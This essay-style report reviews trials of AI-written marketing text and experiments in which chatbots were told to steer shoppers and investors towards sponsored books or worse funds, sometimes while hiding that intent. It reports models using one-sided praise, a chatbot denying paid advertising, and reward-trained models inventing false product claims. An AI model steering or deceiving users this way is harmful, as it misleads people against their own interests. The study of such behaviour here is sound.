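*Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods. Mercari emailed more than a million people who had bought something in the past six months but had not opened its app for at least a week. Every email contained items recommended for its recipient. In the control group, the title named the first item and added that others were on sale. In the other group, GPT-4o mini wrote a title meant to reflect a theme shared by several of the items. The same system chose the items for both groups, so better product choice should not explain any difference between them.

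Over one week, the AI titles raised the email open rate by 0.46%, which was not statistically significant. They also raised the rate at which people tapped on items inside the emails by 23.6%, a clearly significant increase. Jobson and colleagues suspect that the new titles gave people a better idea of what the emails contained, so those who opened them were more interested.

The share of people who bought anything on Mercari was 0.42% lower with the AI titles, a difference well within chance. Working back from the published statistics gives an interval of roughly −10% to +9% for this difference. The trial can't exclude a useful gain in buyers, but the 24% rise in taps did not bring a detectable one. The system also sent 0.9% fewer emails to the AI group. Jobson and colleagues do not give a reason, but some titles may have failed to generate in time.

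Both groups got personalised titles, since even the template named an item chosen for the recipient. The trial therefore tests whether a model writes better titles than a template, but doesn't measure whether personalised titles do better than generic ones.

### Trials that come closer to the wording

Some companies have changed only which products they suggest. *Merge and Branch* (2026) reports a two-week trial at a large US shopping platform, where a language model suggested products from people's shopping histories but wrote no text. Paid orders per user rose by 0.62% and sales by 0.40%. A system that picks products and writes about them could therefore show a gain of this size even if nobody read the text.

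Other studies have changed only who or what writes the text. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran three randomised trials at Wine Access, an online wine shop with 27,500 email subscribers. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both work, AI-written and human-written emails performed similarly in one of the trials, but the AI emails cost far less to produce. For a shop, that saving may matter more than a small rise in clicks. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) covers three trials at a video game company, where AI revision raised email open rates by up to 22%. The effects on whether customers stayed were less consistent, so early gains may not last.

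Increases can be very large when a trial changes the text along with other things, but the text may account for only part of them. Abboud, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences*, tested their own company's software on 6.4 million users of an app for taxis and food delivery. Sales through one of the app's features rose by 25% to 43%. The software chose the timing, frequency and content of its messages, and sent them in addition to the ones everybody already received, so some of the increase may come from reminding people more often. *PushDualGen* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, where one model picked a video and wrote the notification for it. Clicks rose by 0.43%, but the trial doesn't show how much of that came from the choice of video and how much from the wording.

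The best attempt to isolate the effect of personalised wording comes from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *HLLM-Creator*, sorted users into 256 groups by the advertisements they had clicked, then had a model write titles for the groups most likely to want each product. A title might call something a must-have for office workers. Douyin already chose each advertisement's title from several candidates, some of them written by AI, and the researchers added the personalised titles to those candidates. When Douyin's system chose a personalised title, the test group saw it, while the control group saw the best of the other titles.

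The design is clever because both groups saw the same advertisements and the old system already used AI writing. The personalised titles raised the click-through rate by 1.8%, so an advertisement that used to get 1,000 clicks would get about 1,018. Across the whole trial, a measure that multiplies advertisers' bids by the number of conversions rose by 0.3%. But part of the gain may come from having more texts to choose from, as with Meta's AdLlama. A stricter test would have added the same number of new generic titles to those the system could choose from for the control group.

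For the Douyin system, Chen and colleagues discarded about three quarters of the sample titles they had generated for training because a checker found invented details in them. After training, 75% of the model's titles passed the same check, and a further filter removed bad ones before they ran. The researchers note that titles with invented details may be better personalised, which is also why the boots shop might be tempted to write "waterproof".

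Only one of these trials clearly based its messages on individual purchase histories, and it used video. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, worked with an Indian seller of eco-friendly products and reached 21,328 existing customers through WhatsApp. One group received a video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador delivered a message based on the customer's past purchases. The others received a personalised image or a generic video. The personalised videos raised engagement by 6 to 9 percentage points, far more than any title or notification did. But each customer saw only one advertisement, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that the researchers ask whether the novelty of the technology caused the clicks. That novelty would probably fade as customers saw more of these videos.

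Live trials therefore leave the same gap as the laboratory experiments, with no clean test of written pitches based on purchase histories. Cost may be one reason. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each version needs roughly

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

shoppers, where p is the usual conversion rate and d is the change to be detected. If 2% of the boots shop's visitors normally buy and a personalised pitch raises that by 3%, to 2.06%, the formula gives about 870,000 people per version. Testing personalised, generic and mismatched pitches would take 2.6 million visitors, which only a very large shop could find for one pair of boots. A smaller one would have to pool many products, or settle for counting clicks.

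## What happens when an assistant promotes a sponsor's products

Steering means moving shoppers towards products chosen for the seller's or a sponsor's benefit. When one model answers shoppers' questions, picks the products and describes them, steering can have a much larger effect than rewording one pitch. In the main experiment on such assistants, telling the model to promote certain books more than doubled the share of people who chose them. About 400 people per version were enough to detect this effect, whereas a shop may need hundreds of thousands of visitors to detect the effect of a reworded pitch.

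On an ordinary results page, a paid listing sits among the others and the shopper can skip it. An assistant can promote a product without giving it a separate place, because it controls how every product in the conversation sounds. Suppose the boots shopper asks for something to wear on wet walks, and the maker of the Tarn boots has paid for promotion. The assistant might answer:

> The Tarn boots suit the rainy walks you describe, and buyers love their grip. The Crag boots also handle wet ground, though some buyers find them stiff at first. The Moss boots are leather hiking boots.

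Suppose too that the shop's records support every statement in the answer, but that buyers complain about stiffness as often with the Tarn boots as with the Crag boots. The answer mentions stiffness only for the Crag boots, and gives no reason to want the Moss boots. Its statement precision would still be 100%, because checking each claim separately doesn't reveal that the assistant left out the same drawback for the sponsor's boots.

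### Five ways to offer a book

In early 2026, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro ran the main experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asking 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and cost $7.40 on average. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to count as sponsored.

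Some participants used a search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In the neutral chat, sponsored books came first in a row of suggestions, but every book kept its original description. In the three persuasive chats, the model had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books. One of these chats came with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label next to each of them. In another, the model also had to hide its intent.

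After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The last column shows how the share of participants who kept the book changed, in percentage points.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Kept the book | Change after the reveal |
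|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasive chat with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Persuasive chat with hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Placing sponsored books at the top of the search page hardly helped them, as people chose them at close to the 20% rate expected from random picking. People chose them slightly more often after the neutral chat than with search, but the difference is within chance. Instructing the model to persuade raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chat, equivalent to winning over nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked another book. The five models did not differ clearly in how well they persuaded.

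The experiment used no purchase histories, so the models had to learn people's tastes from the conversation. Software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no better suited to the reader than the other suggestions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro expect that a real advertiser who matched products to people could have a stronger effect. That seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

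### Faint praise for the rest

To find out how the models persuaded people, the researchers had three other language models label the tactics in the book descriptions from 1,207 persuasive conversations. They counted a tactic only when all three labellers agreed, then compared how often it appeared in descriptions of sponsored and other books.

The assistant used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book and almost none of the others. Its descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. It rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false, and did so only three percentage points more often for sponsored books. Unverifiable praise, such as a plausible remark about what critics thought, appeared 43 points more often for sponsored books. A check on statement precision would catch this praise but would entirely miss two of the three tactics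 in the next table.

The middle columns show how much more or less often a tactic appeared for sponsored books, in percentage points. The last column gives an estimate of how many more people chose a sponsored book when the model used the tactic entirely one-sidedly rather than evenly.

| Tactic | Persuasive chat | Hidden intent | Associated rise in sponsored choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings about a book | −55 | −38 | 20.9 points |
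| Flat, minimal description | −42 | −8 | 18.9 points |
| Linking a book to the reader's tastes | +65 | +33 | 11.8 points |

Linking a book to the reader was associated with more persuasion, but the increase was smaller than for adding caveats about rival books. This order is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 11 to 31 points for caveats and from about 4 to 20 for personal links. Enthusiasm may matter as much as either, but the models used it so consistently that there were almost no pitches without it for comparison.

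These are only associations, because the models decided when to use each tactic. Someone who asks for slow mysteries set in Iceland gives the model plenty to link to, and may also be easier to please than someone who types "a good book". To measure the effect of personal links, researchers would have to forbid the model to use them in some conversations, chosen at random.

When the model had to hide its intent, it mostly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions. Multiplying that 34-point change by the association in the table gives about 6 points of lost persuasion. The same calculation gives just under 4 points each for fewer personal links and fewer caveats. Persuasion actually fell by 20.5 points. A covert assistant therefore seems to lose some persuasive power by describing rival products more fairly, though it still sold far more sponsored books than the neutral chat.

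### A dollar or the book

People in the persuasive chats were about as willing as everyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro take this as a sign of real conviction. It is evidence against the idea that people agreed to a sponsored book just to end the conversation, since they could have taken the dollar afterwards. It is much weaker evidence that the steering did no harm.

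A choice between a book and $1 can only detect large losses. Suppose a participant would have picked a book worth $3 to them, but the chatbot talks them into one worth $1.50. They lose half the value, but the test misses it because they would choose either book over $1. More than 60% of participants in every version gave up their book for a dollar, so most were not very attached to it. In a pilot with a $2 bonus, nearly everyone took the money.

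Participants decided after hearing the chatbot's praise but before reading a page, so the keep rate measures the description's persuasiveness, not its effectiveness.

The experiment also removed two common reasons why a sponsored product is a bad buy. A seller may raise the price to cover the cost of promotion, but participants got the books for free. A company may also pay to promote something that isn't selling on its merits, but a random book from a list of favourites is probably decent. Even for these books, the comparison is imprecise, since the keep rate was 4.6 points higher in the main persuasive chat than with search, with an interval from −4.7 to +13.8.

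The reveal did change some minds. In the main persuasive chat, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them now took the dollar, while five people switched the other way. So about one in six gave up a book they had wanted a few minutes earlier, though nothing about the book itself had changed. This average includes people whose book was not sponsored, who had less reason to reconsider. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the e-books and paid their price in cash, but participants did not know this when they chose.)

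A shop could not have detected the steering from satisfaction scores, because people rated the persuasive and neutral chats equally, at about 4.16 out of 5. They rated both above search, which scored 3.85.

### Who notices the push

Only 22% of people in the main persuasive chat reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named as favoured were sponsored. Average accuracy was 17.9%, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. It fell to 9.5% when the model hid that it was promoting books and rose to 35.1% with the label and warning.

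Oddly, 60% of the people given a warning and labels reported no bias. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that they saw the labels but did not connect them with the way the chatbot argued. The 60% may also include people who recognised the promotion but didn't think open promotion counts as bias.

Noticing the steering may not protect people much. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had a GPT-4 shopping assistant steer people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase, with instructions not to lie. About 61% of participants noticed the steering, perhaps because favouritism is easier to spot with only two products.

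Among those who noticed, 67% chose product A when the assistant favoured it and 37% when it favoured product B. Among those who did not notice, the figures were 76% and 31%. The effect was about a third smaller among those who noticed, though they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Across both groups, Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of people would switch products if the assistant favoured the other one. This estimate compares assistants favouring opposite products, so the shift relative to a neutral assistant is probably smaller, perhaps around half.

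### Advertisements inside the answer

An assistant can also promote products when the user hasn't asked to shop. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that works advertisements into its ordinary answers. As a person chats, a language model predicts their age, interests and personality. Software then randomly picks one of ten products related to the topic, as a stand-in for an advertising auction, and the chatbot mentions it in its reply. The profile is based on at most half an hour of conversation and includes no purchases.

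In one study, 179 people used a chatbot that showed no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link under the reply. Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Of the 58 people with the "Sponsored" link, about half never noticed it, and at most four clicked it to find out why they were seeing the product.

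About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertisements, and several told it to stop. This suggests that the chatbot should explain the advertisements in the conversation, where people look for an explanation, but only if it answers truthfully. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise when they asked.

When the chatbot used GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Ratings were lower with the "Sponsored" link, and when the researchers asked directly about advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive. Each combination of model and version had only about 30 people, so the differences in ratings are uncertain. The study also didn't compare personalised advertisements with unpersonalised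 ones, so it can't show whether personalising them made any difference.

Promotion can spread beyond recommendations. When one participant asked for help with a cover letter, the chatbot wrote that they used an advertiser's design service, Canva, to make classroom materials. The boots pitch told a shopper something false about their own life, but this promotion was in a letter that the participant might have sent to an employer.

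### A loss in pence

Nobody can say exactly how much a reader loses by taking the wrong novel. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a right answer. Participants in their online experiment received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, worth 25 pence, and decided how much of it to invest in an index fund every time. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same invented index. The payout from either fund is

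(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − management fee) × growth

Growth is the same for both funds, so only the fees matter. Provider A charges 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final balance, and provider B charges 6 units and 3%. Ignoring growth, someone investing 100 units would end up with 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 from A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 from B. Someone investing 45 units would end up with 39.1 from A and 37.8 from B. A therefore costs more for anyone investing 67 units or more, and B costs more for everyone else, whatever the market does.

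At the average growth rate, an investor who puts in all 100 units ends up with about £2.54 from B or £2.48 from A. Choosing A costs them between five and six pence, or 2.2% of the final sum. On a £50,000 pot, that would be about £1,100.

A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini was told to favour one of the funds, picked at random. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. That figure rose to 87.2% when the chatbot favoured the better fund and fell to 34.4% when it favoured the worse one. If 29 more out of 100 savers with £50,000 pots made this mistake, they would lose about £32,000 in total. This shows the scale of the possible loss but is not a forecast, since people might well take more care over £50,000 than over a few pence.

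The chatbot gave bad advice even though the same model identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. It could also make a true point in favour of either fund, since each charges one fee that is lower than the other's.

Among investors for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot favoured fund A, so being able to choose well alone gave little protection against biased advice. Investors for whom A was better had the most to gain from honest help, since only 28.1% chose correctly alone, compared with between 74% and 86% when a chatbot favoured A.

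Greubel and colleagues also tested human advisers, who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. When that was the worse fund, 48.8% of investors chose the better one after talking to an untrained adviser, and 38.4% did after talking to a professional financial adviser. The professionals were nearly as good as the chatbot at steering investors to the worse fund. But a bank can run the chatbot for every customer at once and choose which fund it favours with a single line in its instructions.

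### What a label needs to tell people

In another version of the fund experiment, the chatbot was presented as the bank's own, and investors were told that the bank's earnings depended on which fund they chose. This made no detectable difference. When the chatbot favoured the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% without the disclosure. But investors were not told which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they didn't know which way to correct for the bias.

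The label in the book experiment identified the promoted products. Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, but the interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the label may have helped a little or not at all. The comparison is also weakened by timing, because the group without labels took part in January 2026 and the group with them in February. In some labelled chats, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

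More revealing disclosures can work, at least in politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and another saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

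The table compares the four disclosures. For politics, influence is the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale. For funds, it is the difference between the share of people who chose the better fund when the chatbot favoured it and the share who chose it when the chatbot favoured the other fund.

| What people learned | Experiment | Influence without it | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
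| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| The bank has an interest in the choice | Greubel and colleagues | 52.8 points | 54.8 points |
| The chatbot promotes some books, and which ones | *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | 61.2% chose one | 55.5% chose one |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |

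The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this, including the group with no label. Seeing the chatbot's instructions showed people what it was trying to do, and they argued back more in their own minds. They saw the aim, the method and the order to conceal it together, so the experiment can't show which part mattered.

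An equivalent notice for the boots would read something like "The maker of the Tarn boots pays us, and we have told this assistant to recommend them and say less about the others." This is far more useful than the word "Sponsored" because it gives the shopper a reason to look again at the Crag and the Moss. Whether it would halve the effect on sales is unknown, because people often already have opinions about a policy and may have reasons ready to resist persuasion, while a shopper may know nothing about the boots.

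Sellers are unlikely to volunteer such a notice. In the political experiment, people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. A business could also write a misleading notice, so someone would have to check it against the assistant's actual instructions.

Surveys of trust are a poor way to judge whether a label works. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a study with 2,610 participants that tested labels warning that an AI flatters its users. The labels slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and their wish to return to it, but did not reduce its influence on them. A company that measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the labels worked.

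### Keeping promotion out of the descriptions

The strongest evidence for separating advice from promotion comes from the two unlabelled book chats run at the same time. Both put the sponsored books first, but only one included an instruction to promote them. Leaving out that instruction cut the share of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 26.8%, a much bigger change than any label produced. Without it, the models also described sponsored and other books in nearly identical style.

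Even with this separation, few people in the neutral chat noticed that sponsored books came first, and some gave up their book when they found out. A shop would therefore need to label the paid places as well. ChatGPT separates its advertisements more strictly, putting them in a labelled box below an answer that a different system writes. None of these experiments tested that layout, but a neutral answer next to a clearly marked advertisement should leave much less room to steer customers.

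A writing model that isn't told about a payment has no reason to run down rival products, but it also can't disclose the payment, as with the original boots pitch. The shop's software could solve this by adding a fixed line about the payment after the model finishes writing.

Greubel and colleagues propose a further safeguard for funds that offer the same benefits. If one always costs the customer more, the assistant should not recommend it unless the firm records a reason specific to that customer. A shop could apply this rule when several merchants sell the same boots at different prices. The rule would not help with a choice between different boots, where the costlier pair may be worth the money.

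A shop or an outside auditor can test for steering between different products by assigning sponsorship at random, as in the book experiment. They would ask the assistant the same question many times, marking the Tarn boots as sponsored in half the runs and the Crag boots in the other half. If the assistant always attaches the complaint about stiffness to the unsponsored pair, it is steering.

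## When a personalised pitch is manipulation

An assistant that mentions stiffness only when it describes the unsponsored boots is steering its customers, and few of them may notice. Many people would call that manipulation. Philosophers and lawyers define the word in several ways, and the same pitch can be manipulation under one definition but not under another.

The table shows four pitches for the boots, whose maker has paid for first place. The open pitch is true and relevant, and it discloses the payment. Each of the other three differs from it in one main way.

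| Pitch | What the shopper reads | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Two of your reviews mention leaks. These boots are water-resistant, not fully waterproof. Their maker paid for them to appear first." | Nothing |
| Silent | "Two of your reviews mention leaks. These boots are water-resistant, not fully waterproof." | The shop leaves out the payment |
| False | "Two of your reviews mention leaks. These boots are waterproof. Their maker paid for them to appear first." | The boots are not waterproof |
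| Timed | "A slip on wet rock is worse with a child on your back. These boots grip well in the wet. Their maker paid for them to appear first." | The shop sends it when the shopper seems worried |

For the timed pitch, suppose instead that the shopper bought the child carrier for their own small daughter and that the boots do grip well. The shopper spends the evening looking at first-aid kits and children's helmets. The shop's system infers that the shopper is a worried parent and sends the message at eleven at night.

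### Influence the shopper cannot see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". It contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and with coercion, whose victims have only one acceptable option but understand what is happening to them.

In one example, a person loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them, not manipulating them, because the temptation is obvious. If other friends secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, they are manipulating the person, even though this helps the person do what they already think best.

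An influence can be hidden even when the message is visible. Smokers know roughly why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. The silent pitch is similar if shoppers assume that the boots are listed first because they suit the shopper. The case for calling it manipulation is weaker on a page of search results, where many people expect paid listings.

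Susser and colleagues look for three features in a manipulative practice: it is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it targets the individual. Only the first is essential, though targeting makes matters worse. The timed pitch has all three. It is hidden in that the shopper learns who paid but not why the message came that night. The pitch resembles their clearest case, which comes from a Facebook document leaked in 2017. According to an Australian newspaper, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt vulnerable. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the tools were for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that the practice is manipulative, and leave open only Facebook's part in it.

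### Influence that leads to a mistake

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation in terms of the influenced person's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) quotes his 1996 definition of manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". The norms are the ideals that a belief should be true, that an emotion should suit the situation, and that attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice.

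By this test, the false pitch is clearly manipulative if the shop knows the truth. Susser and colleagues point out that the ideals in Noggle's account are the manipulator's own, so a shop that believed the boots were waterproof would be mistaken but not manipulative. The silent pitch is manipulative only if the shop wants people to believe that it ranked the boots on merit.

Whether the timed pitch is manipulative depends on how dangerous the walk is. Carrying a child over wet rock is risky, so some worry is appropriate and the message may even be useful. But if the message makes an anxious parent dwell on a remote danger, it is manipulative even though every sentence in it is true.

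In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) now treats all manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. According to the encyclopedia, such mistakes include acting against one's own better judgement. The timed pitch would therefore also count as manipulation if the parent knows the purchase can wait until morning but gives in to the pressure.

Suppose the shop added a sentence to the timed pitch: "We are writing tonight because your searches suggest you are worried about your daughter." The influence would no longer be hidden, so Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. Noggle still could, if the fear were out of proportion. Noggle's view fits ordinary usage better, because people complain of manipulation when someone nags them or makes them feel guilty, and those tactics are rarely secret. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but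 warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

### Influence that leaves too little room for thought

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate. On this view, manipulation comes in degrees. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a warning about deer on the road clearly isn't, and a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages is somewhere in between.

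The timed pitch probably counts as manipulation to some degree, because the shop chose an hour when the parent was likely to act on worry instead of comparing soles. The silent pitch gives the shopper facts to think about but withholds one that would help them judge the source. Sunstein also mentions sellers who make a real feature look far more important than it is. A pitch only about the boots' weight could do that without saying anything false.

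Susser and colleagues object to the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition of manipulation, because how much reflection is enough depends on one's values. Suppose the police trick a kidnapper to save a hostage. If the trick is justified, they argue, it would seem to have engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, yet Sunstein wants to call it manipulation. Sunstein's draft contains an answer, which is that "sufficiently" refers to how much the person reflects, and whether the trick is justified is a separate matter. That resolves the kidnapper case, but it leaves open how much reflection a shop's pitch for a pair of boots should engage.

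Sunstein suggests that a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards is a practical sign of manipulation. In the book experiment, some people gave up their book once they learned which titles were sponsored. They may have felt betrayed or simply disliked sponsorship.

The next table applies the three accounts to the four pitches.

| Pitch | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Too little reflection |
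|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | No | No |
| Silent | Yes, if shoppers assume the order reflects merit | Only if the shop wants them to assume it | Slightly |
| False | Yes, if the shop means to mislead | Yes, if the shop knows the truth | Perhaps, though "lie" is the plainer word |
| Timed | Yes, and it is the clearest case | Only if the fear is excessive or the parent acts against their better judgement | Probably |

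### Finding the worried parent

Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, predicted that companies would learn to do what the timed pitch does. The paper builds on the work of legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that companies profit from mental shortcuts most people share. For example, a price of $9.99 works because buyers see it as closer to $9 than to $10. Competition may not stop this, since companies that avoid such tricks can lose business to those that use them.

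A company that records what each customer does, and can reach them at any hour, no longer has to rely on weaknesses that customers share. Calo argues that it can discover each person's own weak moments, or even trigger them. For example, a doughnut shop could wait until someone who is trying not to snack is least likely to resist, and then text them. Calo also cites a marketing study that advised companies to sell beauty products to women on Monday mornings, supposedly their "prime vulnerability moments". Tseng (2025), in *Making Vulnerability*, identifies PHD as the firm behind the study and describes the outrage that followed. Because the study treated all women alike, it shows what advertisers hoped to exploit, but it doesn't show that they could find one person's weak moment.

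It is uncertain how well such targeting works. Spending is a poor predictor of personality, and the phone advertisement written for anxious people appealed to them no more than to others. However, a shop can notice that someone spent an evening searching for first-aid kits without knowing their personality. A system that tests different sending times could also find that messages about children sell best at night, even if no one at the shop had thought about anxiety.

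Susser and colleagues quote Calo's view that the real warning sign is influence combined with "divergent interests". If the boots had the best grip in the shop and nobody had paid to promote them, a late message might be a helpful reminder. When companies pay for ranking, the parent's worry helps sell whichever boots are sponsored. Susser and colleagues think a deeper harm remains even when the purchase turns out well, because people want their choices to be their own. They cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his apartment's furniture himself even though a decorator might do it better.

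### When nobody chose the word

A shop may send the false pitch without anyone there deciding to lie. As in the earlier click example, a model can learn to write "waterproof" because the word attracts more clicks than "water-resistant". Susser and colleagues require someone to intend to hide the influence, and Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt. Read strictly, neither definition covers this case, even though the pitch harms the shopper as much as a deliberate lie would.

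Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, address this problem directly. They don't settle on one definition, but examine four things that a definition might include:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way raises the system's reward during training. Rewarding clicks gives the model an incentive to write "waterproof".
- **Intent:** observers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This does not require consciousness, but it does exclude flukes.
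- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. The answer depends on the comparison, which for the boots could be an honest pitch or no pitch at all.

Intent is the hardest of these to establish. Carroll and colleagues suggest testing whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep or increase its influence. A tester could have the model describe the same boots to many accounts. If it writes "waterproof" to everyone, it may have misread the specifications. If it writes the word only to people who have complained about leaks, it behaves as though it chooses the claim for its effect. But it might be echoing the complaint, as models sometimes do, without having learned that the word sells. Training a second model without the click reward and checking whether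 the pattern disappears would help distinguish these two explanations.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. This definition is hard to apply to the silent pitch, because the model that writes the pitch may have no information about the payment, and the recommender that factors in the payment doesn't write any text. The pitch steers the user without mentioning the payment only because the shop connected the two systems.

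The encyclopedia describes several ways to treat such cases. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that software manipulates anyone, or say that software manipulates in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method reveals real reasons to the other person. Marcia Baron similarly argues that wanting a result and being reckless about the means can be enough for manipulation.

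Negligence is the most useful standard for a shop. The shop wants sales, chooses what the model is rewarded for, and can check what the model writes against the boots' specifications. If it knows that training on clicks can encourage false claims and still checks nothing, it can't excuse itself by saying that the model picked the word. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for their systems, even when the systems behave unpredictably.

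### The case for the shop

Nobody can browse everything a large online shop sells. If a shop knows a customer hates leaky boots, it helps them by finding suitable pairs and mentioning water resistance first. Defenders of advertising argue that it tells consumers about alternatives, which helps them choose well and keeps supply and prices in line with demand. Personalisation should make that information more useful.

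Every seller also has to select facts, because no one can describe a boot completely in 25 words. It is better to select the facts that matter to this customer than those that matter to an imaginary average one. And adults know that shops want to sell, so they make allowances for it, as they do when a market trader calls the strawberries the best in town.

The evidence partly supports this defence. The encyclopedia cites Robert Arrington, who argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips, who concluded in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate its power. The experiments on personalised wording mostly found small gains or none. Critics may also need better evidence of harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show whether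 online manipulation reduces autonomy.

Calling a choice manipulated can be condescending too. According to the encyclopedia, Sarah Skwire criticises the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for seeing manipulation behind purchases that they themselves consider irrational. A parent who buys good boots at eleven at night may have thought the purchase through.

This defence of the open pitch is convincing. The pitch uses the shopper's own reviews and passes all three tests, so personalisation is not manipulation in itself.

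### Advice that is really selling

A seller has to leave some facts out of a pitch, but that doesn't excuse leaving out whatever would change the customer's mind. The encyclopedia has a similar example in its discussion of nudges. A man on a crowded train is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Carroll and colleagues give an example of such selection, in which someone who wants to stop a friend boarding a plane tells them only about real, recent crashes.

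The most serious reply is that adults can make allowances for selling only when they recognise it, and a pitch built from private data can look like disinterested advice. "Two of your reviews mention leaks" sounds as if it came from someone who had read the complaints and looked for a solution. The detail is accurate, which makes the shop seem attentive, but it is not evidence that the boots are good. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it, so readers must be especially vigilant to spot it. Most people in the book experiment reported no bias.

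Shoppers also can't compare what they read. If a shop prints "waterproof" on a poster, a rival, a journalist or a customer can challenge it. But if the shop uses the word only in messages to people who have complained about leaks, each of them sees one message and has no reason to suspect that other people saw a different one. Carroll and colleagues report a related concern from the legal scholar Lauren Willis, that companies may produce so many personalised versions (the phone-message trial used millions) that they can't monitor them all or recover them later.

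Small average effects are only partly reassuring. Even if personalisation adds only one sale per 1,000 messages, the extra buyers could all be worried parents. The effects were also not small when an assistant controlled the whole conversation.

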